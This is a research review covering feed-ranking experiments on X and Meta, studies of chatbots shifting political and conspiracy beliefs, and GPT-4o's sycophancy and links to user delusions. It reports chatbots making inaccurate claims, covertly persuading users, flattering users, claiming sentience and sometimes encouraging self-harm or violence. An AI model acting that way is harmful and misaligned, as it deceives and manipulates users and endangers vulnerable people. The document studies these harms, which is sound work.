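The results from X and Meta conflict less than they seem to. On both companies' platforms, switching people from an algorithmic to a chronological feed left their political attitudes much the same. Attitudes on X shifted when people switched the algorithm on, which nobody has tested on Facebook or Instagram. The X experiment therefore weakens the case that Facebook's algorithm is politically harmless, but it is not evidence that Facebook's algorithm did harm.

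The outcomes differ too. The Meta studies concentrated on polarisation, and Gauthier and colleagues also found no effect on it. The effects they did find were on opinions about news events, which are probably easier to change than feelings about a party. A feed can make some people more conservative without making them more hostile to Democrats.

This doesn't explain the experiment with hostile posts, which changed feelings towards the other party directly. That experiment differed mainly in its treatment. Stanford University's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* (2025) describes the earlier changes, such as chronological ranking, as blunt instruments, and the figures support this. Facebook's chronological feed reduced the share of uncivil posts by only 1.4 percentage points, while Piccardi and colleagues reduced hostile posts from 10.6% of the feed to about 1%,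 a drop nearly seven times as large.

If Facebook users react to such posts exactly as X users do, and the effect is proportional to the reduction, the chronological feed would have made Facebook users about 0.3 degrees warmer towards the other party. The Meta experiment could not have reliably detected an effect much smaller than 0.7 points. Both results could therefore be right even if the platforms affect people in the same way. This calculation is rough, because the two studies defined hostile content differently and the effect may not be proportional.

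In Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation*, the computer scientist Daniel Gayo Avello says the new experiment appears to contradict the one that Meta approved. Quattrociocchi gives the better explanation on the same page: changing the political slant of a feed often does little, while changing the amount of animosity has a measurable effect. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the team behind the longer experiment also attributes the difference mainly to the algorithms tested.

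The size of the treatment could also explain why the two experiments on X seem to conflict. Gauthier and colleagues saw no increase in affective polarisation from switching X's algorithm on, even though Milli and colleagues found that the algorithm selects more hostile posts, and Piccardi and colleagues found that hostile posts make people colder towards their opponents. X's chronological feed also contains plenty of hostility, so switching between the feeds probably changes a person's exposure far less than a filter built to remove nearly all of it. The effect of switching may have been too small to detect. The filter experiment therefore shows what a different ranking could achieve, not how much X's own algorithm polarises its users.

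The platforms differ most in how much politics they carry. Political posts made up about 7% of what the median Facebook user saw in 2020, but about half of the algorithmic feed in the study of X by Gauthier and colleagues. Piccardi and colleagues excluded people whose feeds were less than 5% political, about a quarter of those they screened. The median among everyone screened was 12%, so the typical X user sees less politics than the participants did and would probably react less. The explanation based on new follows also depends on the platform introducing users to accounts they don't follow. X does this often, while Instagram did it much less before it changed its feed in 2021.

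Timing is a weaker explanation, because the experiment with hostile posts found an effect during a presidential campaign, when researchers had suggested that voters' feelings are too settled to change. It ran in the weeks when a gunman shot at Trump and Joe Biden withdrew from the race. Opinions may have been easier to shift in summer 2023, when the investigations into Trump were still developing. Meta's emergency measures in 2020 may also have hidden an effect.

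X's feed has changed since both experiments. Beckwith, in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes*, quotes the political scientists Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker, who warn that findings about Twitter from four years earlier "might not be relevant to X today". But researchers can repeat these experiments without the company's help. Running the same filter for hostile posts on Facebook alone would be particularly useful, because it would show how much the platform matters when the treatment stays the same.

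## How far chatbots can shift political beliefs

A chatbot could in principle change political views more directly than a social media feed, because it writes its own arguments and can answer each objection as the user raises it, while a recommender system can only choose among posts that other people have written. To test this, researchers usually ask people to rate their agreement with a political statement, discuss it with a chatbot instructed to persuade them, and rate it again. In the newest experiments, these conversations shift opinions more than campaign advertisements do. Chatbots have had far less influence in everyday use, partly because people rarely have such conversations unless a researcher asks them to.

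### Three experiments on 707 issues

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these studies and was conducted with adults in the UK. The published version reports 76,977 responses from 42,357 people, some of whom took part more than once. Each person discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, which ranged from small open models to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, among the most capable of early 2025. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid. The researchers then compared participants' opinions, on a 0-to-100 scale, with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

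On average, a conversation moved opinions 9.4 points towards the chatbot's side, and 15.2 points among people who had disagreed at the start. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

In the British study, a conversation with GPT-4.5 moved opinions by 10.5 points, compared with 6.9 for a 200-word message by the same model. In a smaller American study, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that neither interaction nor tailoring made messages clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The British study had many more participants, so it could detect smaller differences.

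Hackenburg and colleagues varied several features of the chatbots to see which ones mattered:

| Change to the chatbot | Extra shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.5 |
| Software that picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.3 |
| Instruction to rely on facts and evidence | 2.3 |
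| Information about the user | 0.4 |

The first row shows the effect of model size. Larger models were more persuasive when the researchers gave them all the same post-training, the training a model receives after it has learned to predict text. Among commercial models, which companies post-train in different ways, size had no reliable effect. Two versions of GPT-4o differed in persuasiveness by more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

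The researchers also post-trained models themselves, using a reward model that predicted how far each possible reply would change the user's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and the software sent the one with the highest score. Post-training increased persuasiveness by up to 51%. With this method, a version of Llama small enough to run on a laptop became at least as persuasive as the GPT-4o of August 2024. Restricting access to the largest models would therefore not prevent small groups from obtaining persuasive chatbots. The method added much less to commercial models, about 0.6 points, and training models to imitate the most successful conversations had no measurable effect.

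Personalisation made little difference, despite years of concern about "microtargeting". Some chatbots received the user's initial opinion and reasons, and others also used details such as age and party. No method added more than 1 point.

### Persuasion by volume of claims

Providing information was the most effective of eight persuasion strategies. Chatbots instructed to use facts and evidence shifted beliefs by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points from a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the user's moral values and deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens at length and shares personal experiences, both did worse than the basic instruction.

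Hackenburg and colleagues attribute this to information density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with 0.3 points more persuasion, or 4.5 points for 15 more claims. Across all the chatbot versions tested, information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness. These figures are correlations, so they don't establish that adding claims makes a chatbot more persuasive.

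The chatbots' claims were often wrong, and the most persuasive chatbots were wrong more often. An AI model with web search checked 466,769 claims and rated 81% of them accurate. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. The newer GPT-4o's share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% when it was instructed to use information.

The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions. Opinions would shift by 15.9 points on average and by 26.1 among people who initially disagreed. A conversation would contain 22.5 claims, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, in an average conversation. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

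The falsehoods themselves may not be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, a senior author of the study, suspects that a chatbot pushed to supply more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*). The false claims damage public knowledge whether or not they persuade. Someone who changes their mind about a tax may also remember several invented statistics, and a survey that measures only their opinion of the tax will not detect this.

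### Chatbots that campaign for a candidate

People may hold weak opinions on many of those 707 issues, but most American voters had firm views about Donald Trump. Hause Lin, Rand and colleagues tested this harder case in a companion study in *Nature*. Two months before the 2024 presidential election, they randomly assigned 2,306 Americans to a chatbot that supported either Trump or Kamala Harris.

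Chatbots moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of traditional advertisements in the previous two elections, Waldron reports. They moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump, though Smithsonian Magazine puts this shift at more than 2. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections, with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. The effect was above 10 points in Massachusetts, on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Voters probably knew less about that measure than about Trump.

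About a third of the effect remained after a month, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025). For the likely Trump voters, that would leave about 1.3 points. Conversations about policy were more persuasive than those about personality, and chatbots that could not use facts were much less persuasive. Although the chatbots were instructed to stay factual, those supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. Rand's colleague Gordon Pennycook points out that right-leaning social media users also share more inaccurate information, which may be where the models learned the pattern.

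Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them. This could have made them more resistant or more attentive than ordinary users. They also rated the candidates and said how they intended to vote, and these answers may change more easily than actual votes.

### Newer models against advertisements and debaters

Models have become more persuasive since these experiments. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), Chen, Kalla and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 and 3.7 were about as persuasive as videos of human advocates, including real campaign advertisements. Chen, Kalla and Le repeated the comparison with four newer models in August 2025 and reported the results in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026). A chatbot raised support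 for giving illegal immigrants cheaper college tuition by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video advertisement. Chatbots also raised opposition to a higher minimum wage by about 14 points, compared with 6 for an advertisement in the earlier study.

Claude models were the most persuasive in both rounds of the experiments, which involved 19,145 people in total, and Grok was the least. The instruction to use information, copied word for word from the British study, did not always make the models more persuasive, even if facts are what usually persuades people. It slightly increased the effect of Claude and Grok but cut that of GPT-4.1 from 17 points to 13.

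*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the most demanding comparison, testing several models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, against five groups of human persuaders. The models moved opinions by about 14 points. Randomly chosen members of the public moved them by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and the winners of a persuasion tournament by 7.2. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved them by 8.3 points after choosing the issues and spending about eight paid hours on research. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a person.

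The debaters then had eight hours of coaching, during which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. Their average rose to 9.7 points, but this improvement could be due to chance.

The AI was no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters only when the researchers held it to human message length and speed. Debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. The limit reduced the AI's claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. This is better evidence that information matters than the correlations in the earlier study, because the researchers imposed the limit themselves. However, the limit also changed the length and pace of the conversation, so the number of claims may not explain the whole difference.

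Participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones. The share of inaccurate claims was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether participants thought their partner had made things up. They also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. A single conversation with a chatbot can therefore still affect opinions months later, but about 85% of the initial change disappears. In a separate experiment, an AI raised donations to a children's charity by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. When participants had another chance to donate four and a half months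 later, neither effect was detectable.

### Conspiracy beliefs can go down or up

Chatbots can also persuade people out of false beliefs. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed in and their reasons for believing it. A chatbot then argued against those reasons. Belief fell by about a fifth on average and was no higher two months later. The result surprised many psychologists, who had assumed that such beliefs serve emotional or social needs and do not respond to evidence.

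The result has held up in several replications. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two, with 2,193 people in total. Average belief fell from 80.5 to 69.6 in the first experiment and from 80.5 to 65.9 in the second. In the second experiment, 23% of those who had leaned towards the theory ended up leaning against it. Average belief in that experiment's control group, which chatted about an unrelated topic, fell by only 1.4 points.

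The researchers also removed parts of the treatment one at a time to see what made it work. The chatbot remained effective when people knew it wanted to change their minds, when the conversation was presented as a debate, and when its replies were half as long. A single tailored message kept about 79% of the effect. Only telling the chatbot not to use facts or reasoned arguments clearly weakened the effect, reducing the drop in belief from 10.9 points to 3.8. Most of the groups had only about 130 people, so the other changes could have weakened the effect by as much as half without the researchers noticing.

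Trust in machines does not explain why chatbots reduce conspiracy beliefs either. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* that the dialogues work even when people think they are talking to a human. A separate team, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), concluded in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* that chatbots succeed despite, not because of, people's awareness that they are talking to an AI.

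Chatbots can raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory to a chatbot that argued for it or against it. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against it. The standard GPT-4o promoted the theories just as readily and almost as effectively. People whose chatbot argued for the theory also rated its arguments more highly and felt they had learned more than people whose chatbot argued against it.

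Other results from these experiments are more reassuring. Belief changes of 40 points or more were over twice as common among people whose chatbot argued against the theory as among those whose chatbot promoted it. A second conversation that corrected the false claims lowered belief by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. When participants wrote mock social media posts, chatbots that argued against a theory had a large positive influence on the posts, while chatbots that promoted one had little influence. The false beliefs might therefore spread less than the corrections.

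When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it raised belief in conspiracy theories by just 4.6 points but was still about as good at lowering it as without the instruction. The newer GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote conspiracy theories. Companies can therefore give the truth an advantage if they choose to, but someone who controls an open model can leave such an instruction out.

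### From the laboratory to the electorate

Chen and colleagues argued in 2025 that persuasion has two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Most experiments measure only acceptance, because participants are paid to have the conversation. A field experiment during the 2026 midterm campaign measured both steps.

For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built a chatbot similar to ChatGPT and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 users to three groups. In one group, the chatbot secretly began to argue against each user's view on universal basic income (regular government payments to everyone). It did this only when a conversation offered a natural opening, such as a question about jobs. The other two groups kept the ordinary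 chatbot, and one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of secret persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. Measured as support for a payment of $1,500 a month, the secret persuasion had an effect of 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance, and the open conversation had an effect of 21 points.

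The chatbot rarely had an opportunity to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the users in the first group had seen any mention of it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the site, but 40% of the group still never came across the subject. It came up in only 3.4% of their conversations, even though the researchers had chosen it because it is relevant to many everyday questions.

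The rarity of the secret arguments only partly explains their weak effect. Even among people who received them, the researchers estimated an effect of 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The secret arguments were also much shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, whereas many of the secret arguments were weeks old by the final survey. If about 40% of the open conversation's effect lasted a month, as in the British study, the remaining effect would be 0.14 standard deviations, about four times that of secret persuasion rather than ten times.

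Users also noticed the chatbot's bias, and were slightly more likely to say it was trying to persuade them and slightly less willing to keep using it. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), DiGiuseppe and Robison found that ChatGPT was worse at correcting economic misconceptions when people saw it as politically biased. A company that pushed harder could therefore lose customers and influence, although Velez and colleagues gave their models only a restrained instruction and did not train them to be more persuasive.

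Together, the studies supply some of the numbers for a rough estimate of the effect on an electorate:

average shift = effect per conversation × share of voters who have one × share of the effect that survives × share that opponents do not cancel

| Scenario | Effect per conversation | Voters reached | Survives | Not cancelled | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential candidate, a month later | 3 points | 5% | 33% | 50% | 0.025 points |
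| Policy issue, a month later | 10 points | 5% | 40% | 50% | 0.1 points |
| Policy issue without opposition, a month later | 10 points | 50% | 40% | 100% | 2 points |
| Policy issue without opposition, ten months later | 10 points | 50% | 14% | 100% | 0.7 points |

The effects and survival rates are roughly those in the experiments, but the reach and the amount of opposition are assumptions. The results are points on an opinion scale, which do not translate directly into votes. The average shift ranges from 0.025 to 2 points, mostly because of differences in reach and opposition. A better estimate of who would talk to a persuasive chatbot would therefore be more useful than another measurement of how persuasive it is.

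In the last week of September 2026, 0.51% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, and only 0.01% asked for advice on how to vote, according to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues. On the researchers' own platform, about 0.7% of conversations were about the midterms.

The share of people who discuss an election with a chatbot is higher than the share of conversations about it, because each person has many conversations. Someone who has 100 conversations during a campaign, each with a 0.51% chance of being about the election, has about a 40% chance of discussing it at least once. But a smaller group of politically engaged people probably accounts for most of these conversations, and their views are usually the hardest to change. An ordinary chatbot's answers to questions about voting are also not usually meant to persuade.

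Campaigns could pay to bring voters to a persuasive chatbot. Chen and colleagues estimated in 2025 that this would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. Newer models may have lowered the cost further, but the researchers found traditional campaigning much easier to expand, because television advertisements can reach people who do not want to discuss politics.

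Counter-persuasion is the least certain part of the calculation. If both parties have equally good chatbots and reach the same voters, most of the effect should cancel out. It would not cancel out if one company controlled the chatbot that most voters used and made it favour one side. If half of all voters used such a chatbot and it worked as well as the secret persuasion in the study by Velez and colleagues, support for a policy would shift by about half a percentage point, which could decide a very close vote. Velez and colleagues point out that outsiders could detect the bias by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions and comparing its answers.

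### AI-made advertisements and swarms of accounts

Much political use of AI does not require voters to start a conversation. For example, campaigns in the 2026 midterms ran advertisements made with AI. Viewers cannot discuss an issue with an advertisement, so research on ordinary political advertising is a better guide to the effect of these advertisements than research on chatbots. Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising at less than 1 percentage point of the vote. The effect may be larger for a fabricated video that deceives people about what a candidate said or did. The chatbot experiments did not test such videos.

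Daniel Schroeder and colleagues warned in 2026 that coordinated swarms of AI accounts could join online communities and create a false impression that many people agree. Hackenburg and colleagues noted the same year that covert influence operations are reportedly already using AI to talk with members of the public, and that AI writes a growing share of social media posts.

A swarm could avoid the main obstacle Velez and colleagues found, because it could reply wherever people were arguing about politics. It would not need long conversations, since a single message had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation in the British study and nearly four-fifths in the work on conspiracy beliefs. But participants in those studies were paid to read the message, while users of a busy platform can scroll past it.

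Pretending to be human would probably not make each message more persuasive. In the 2025 experiments by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot that claimed to be a person changed as many minds as one that admitted to being an AI. The particular danger of a swarm of AI accounts is that people may mistake hundreds of accounts for hundreds of independent opinions. None of these experiments tested for this effect. A test would have to expose whole communities to a swarm to measure effects that spread from person to person.

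## GPT-4o and the reinforcement of delusions

The chatbots in the persuasion experiments tried to change people's minds. A chatbot can also do harm by agreeing too readily, because someone with a false and frightening idea may need to hear an objection. The best-known example is GPT-4o, which OpenAI introduced in ChatGPT in May 2024.

### The update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

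The cause was probably the model's training, which uses several reward signals, such as correctness and safety. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. For example, a candid answer might score 0.8 on the older signals and 0.5 on clicks, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.9. With only the older signals, training would favour the candid answer. If clicks count for 30% of the total, the flattering answer scores 0.76 and the candid one 0.71, so training pushes the model towards flattery.

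OpenAI believes the new signal weakened the main one, which had been limiting sycophancy. But the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and the company's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined to cause the problem.

OpenAI's checks before the launch did not stop the update. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the users' verdict. The user trial was unlikely to expose the problem because it relied largely on the same kind of approval that the training had rewarded.

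By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's hidden instructions that night and restored the previous version over the next two days. It also promised to test for sycophancy and to treat problems with a model's personality as a reason to block a launch. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, but brought the older model back for paying users within days because many of them complained. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

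The faulty update was in use for only a few days, so it can't explain most of the delusions people have linked to GPT-4o. Many of these developed over weeks or months, and some began before the update. The version OpenAI restored was less sycophantic, but it still tended to agree with users.

### A man with no history of mental illness

Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using ChatGPT for office tasks in early 2025. Within weeks, he believed that the universe around him was false and that he had to unplug his mind from it to escape. The chatbot advised him to take more ketamine and to break off contact with his family, and he did both. He continued to spiral even after he came to suspect that the chatbot was flattering him, but he survived. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) recount his case in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling,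 Even in Ideal Bayesians*, drawing on reporting in *The New York Times*.

The case suggests that a serious delusion can develop in someone without a diagnosis. It can't show that the chatbot was the only cause, because Torres was already taking ketamine, which can distort a person's sense of reality. Some people also have a first psychotic episode in their thirties or forties without using a chatbot.

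Psychiatrists define a delusion as a belief that stays fixed despite conflicting evidence. In *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) note that the cases linked to chatbots mostly involve delusions, often grandiose, and typically lack the hallucinations and disordered thought of a psychotic illness such as schizophrenia. Common delusions are that the person has a messianic mission, that the AI is conscious, and that the person and the chatbot are in a romance.

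*What is 'AI Psychosis'?* summarises a classification from *The Lancet Digital Health*, in which a chatbot may trigger symptoms in a healthy person, worsen existing ones, help develop the delusion or become its subject. The example of a trigger is a father with no psychiatric history whose question to a chatbot about the number pi grew, over more than 300 hours of conversation, into a theory of mathematics that could supposedly alter reality. These roles can overlap, but the distinction between the first two matters most for estimating harm, because a chatbot that only worsens existing illness endangers far fewer people than one that makes healthy people ill.

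### How agreement could feed a delusion

Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, propose that user and chatbot reinforce each other. Their title refers to a rare psychiatric condition in which two people share a delusion and strengthen it in each other. The process would work like this:

1. The user voices a suspicion, for example that colleagues left them out of lunch on purpose.
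2. The chatbot, trained on people's approval, treats the suspicion as reasonable and adds to it.
3. The user takes this fluent, confident answer as independent confirmation and becomes more certain.
4. The next message expresses the stronger belief. Because a chatbot bases each answer on the whole conversation so far, its later answers tend to move further in the same direction.

Lonely people may be at particular risk, because they talk to chatbots more and have fewer friends to contradict them. People with psychosis also tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence. Two of the psychiatrists on the team have seen similar patterns in their patients.

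To test whether the loop was plausible, Dohnány and colleagues simulated 300 conversations about the missed lunch. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, played both the chatbot and a user with some degree of paranoia, and another copy rated the paranoia in each message. Each side's paranoia predicted the other's in the next message, somewhat more strongly from user to chatbot (coefficient 0.45) than from chatbot to user (0.37). However, the researchers had instructed some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia, and a language model playing a worried employee may be easier to sway than a real employee. The researchers also describe many aspects of their proposal as speculative.

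Real conversations provide some support for the fourth step. MIT News reports that researchers at MIT and Penn State collected two weeks of people's everyday exchanges with a language model and found that personalisation features often made models more agreeable over long conversations. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (*The Dynamics of Delusion*, 2026) have since used the chat logs of people with delusional thinking to model how influence between user and chatbot builds up and decays.

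It may also be possible to interrupt the loop. *AI Psychosis* (2026) tested chatbots that received a running score of how delusional the user's language was. Adjusting the chatbots' answers based on this score substantially reduced the growth of delusional language.

### A mathematical version of the loop

Agreement might seem dangerous only to people who reason badly. Chandra and colleagues tested this idea with a model of a perfectly logical user who is undecided about whether vaccines are safe. In the model, vaccines are in fact safe. Each round of conversation has four steps:

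1. The user voices one of the two opinions at random, in proportion to their belief. Someone who is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot sees two pieces of evidence. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
3. An impartial chatbot reports one of the two at random. A sycophantic chatbot reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just voiced, and may make it up.
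4. The user assumes the chatbot is impartial and updates their belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives.

Suppose the user is at 50% and says that vaccines worry them. Both pieces of evidence are reassuring, so a sycophantic chatbot invents an alarming one. The user reasons that they would hear alarming evidence 60% of the time if vaccines were dangerous and 40% of the time if they were safe:

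new belief in danger = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.60

The user is now more likely to voice the worry again. A second alarming report would raise their belief that vaccines are dangerous to 69%. Once they have heard 12 more alarming reports than reassuring ones, they are over 99% sure. Their reasoning is valid except that they assume the chatbot is impartial.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. When the chatbot was always sycophantic, half of the simulated users became at least 99% sure of a false claim, because no real evidence reached them and their first remark decided the outcome. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic in 10% of rounds misled significantly more users than an impartial one. Earlier research measured sycophancy rates of 50 to 70% in leading models, though in a different setting.

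Restricting the chatbot to true statements helped but did not solve the problem, because it could still select which truths to report. When the user voices the false belief, an impartial chatbot reports evidence for it 40% of the time. A sycophantic one can do so whenever at least one of the two pieces of evidence supports the belief, which happens 64% of the time (1 − 0.6 × 0.6).

Warning users about sycophancy also helped, because they then estimated how sycophantic the chatbot was and discounted its answers accordingly. When 10 to 50% of answers were sycophantic, warned users were still misled more often than users of an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, the sycophancy became easier to detect and the risk fell. Combining truthful answers with a warning did not remove the risk either.

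However, the risk to warned users is small. By the rules of probability, someone who starts undecided and correctly understands how the chatbot might behave can become 99% sure of a falsehood in at most about 1 in 99 cases, averaged over the levels of sycophancy they thought possible. The model's most dramatic results therefore depend on users who trust the chatbot too much. Chandra and colleagues reply that even a very small increase in risk is dangerous when a billion people use chatbots.

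The user in the model also has no source of evidence except the chatbot. A real person can ask a doctor or a friend, which should make a spiral less likely unless they have stopped talking to other people, as Torres did.

### Experiments with ordinary users

Randomised experiments show that sycophancy affects people who are not delusional. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) first compared 11 models with human advisers. In the 2025 preprint, the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone.

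The preprint then reports two experiments in which researchers randomly assigned 1,604 participants to a sycophantic or a less sycophantic AI. Some participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Participants who received sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers higher, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again.

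These preferences explain why OpenAI's trial with users failed to reveal the April update's sycophancy, and they give companies a commercial reason to keep their chatbots agreeable. The experiments also support the third step of the loop, in which agreement makes a person more certain. But becoming more certain that you were right in an argument with your sister is very different from believing that you live in a false universe. No experiment has shown that sycophancy causes delusions, and it would be unethical to try to induce them.

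People are also poor at protecting themselves from chatbots' flattery. Dohnány and colleagues note that users typically underestimate how sycophantic chatbots are. In studies that Chandra and colleagues review, some people who noticed the flattery became more sceptical, while others accepted or even welcomed it.

### Inside the conversations of 19 users

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied severe cases directly by collecting the chat logs of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm. Many came from a support group, and one had died by suicide. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o where the model is known. The researchers defined 28 types of message and used a language model to label all the logs. Its labels matched those of the human majority on 78% of a sample.

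Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5% of the users' messages. The chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages and attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5%. One told a user that an idea was the kind that becomes "multi-billion-dollar IP". All 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient at some point.

Conversations tended to last more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, whether it came from the user or the chatbot. Such messages may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed may be more likely to write them. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do the same within the next three messages.

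The chatbots responded inconsistently to users in crisis. After 69 messages expressing thoughts of suicide or self-harm, they discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help 56.4% of the time, and encouraged or assisted self-harm 9.9% of the time. After 82 messages about violence towards others, they discouraged violence only 16.7% of the time. The paper gives two conflicting figures for how often they encouraged it, 33% and 17%. One user believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend and wanted to kill its staff. The chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect her and, if he still wanted to "burn them", do it with her beside him.

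These logs show that the first two steps of the loop occur in real cases. It is unclear how much the chatbots contributed to the delusions, because the study had no comparison group of similar people who used chatbots without becoming delusional. The researchers labelled over 70% of the chatbots' messages as sycophantic, but their definition includes summarising what the user has just said, which a good listener also does. Without logs from ordinary users, it is hard to know how unusual that figure is. A sample of 19 volunteers also can't show how common such cases are, which requires company data and hospital records.

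### Giving different chatbots the same delusions

In a *JAMA Psychiatry* study, Shen and colleagues compared versions of ChatGPT by sending each the same single messages. Some were statements that someone with psychosis might plausibly make, and others were similar statements without psychotic content. Clinicians judged the answers to the psychotic statements inappropriate far more often than the answers to the others. Testing single messages can't show whether a chatbot gets worse as a conversation continues, so later studies used longer exchanges.

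Nicholls and colleagues, at the City University of New York and King's College London, simulated a user with symptoms of psychosis and tested five models after three different lengths of earlier conversation. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro often reinforced the user's delusions, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were safer, according to OECD's *AI Chatbots Found to Reinforce Delusions and Encourage Harmful Behavior* (2026) and 404 Media. IBTimes UK's *Grok Told Delusional User Suicide Was 'Readiness'* reports that Grok described the user's suicide as "readiness", whereas Claude urged him to log off and GPT-5.2 refused to draft a delusional letter for him. Nicholls told Futurism, as quoted by PC Gamer, that reinforcing delusions is "a preventable alignment failure, not an inherent property of the technology". The differences between the models support this view, although the study used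 only one simulated patient.

*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic et al., 2026) tested how soon a chatbot detects that something is wrong by sending the same 30 messages, one a day, to 15 models. In the messages, a user first asks a reasonable question about whether companies track his data, says on the third day that he can't sleep because he keeps thinking about being watched, and gradually becomes psychotic.

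Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 began to treat the messages as a possible sign of a mental health problem on days 5 and 6, and GPT-4o did so on day 22. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Sonnet 4 never did so in 30 days. These four became more emotionally supportive as the user got worse, but did not question his beliefs.

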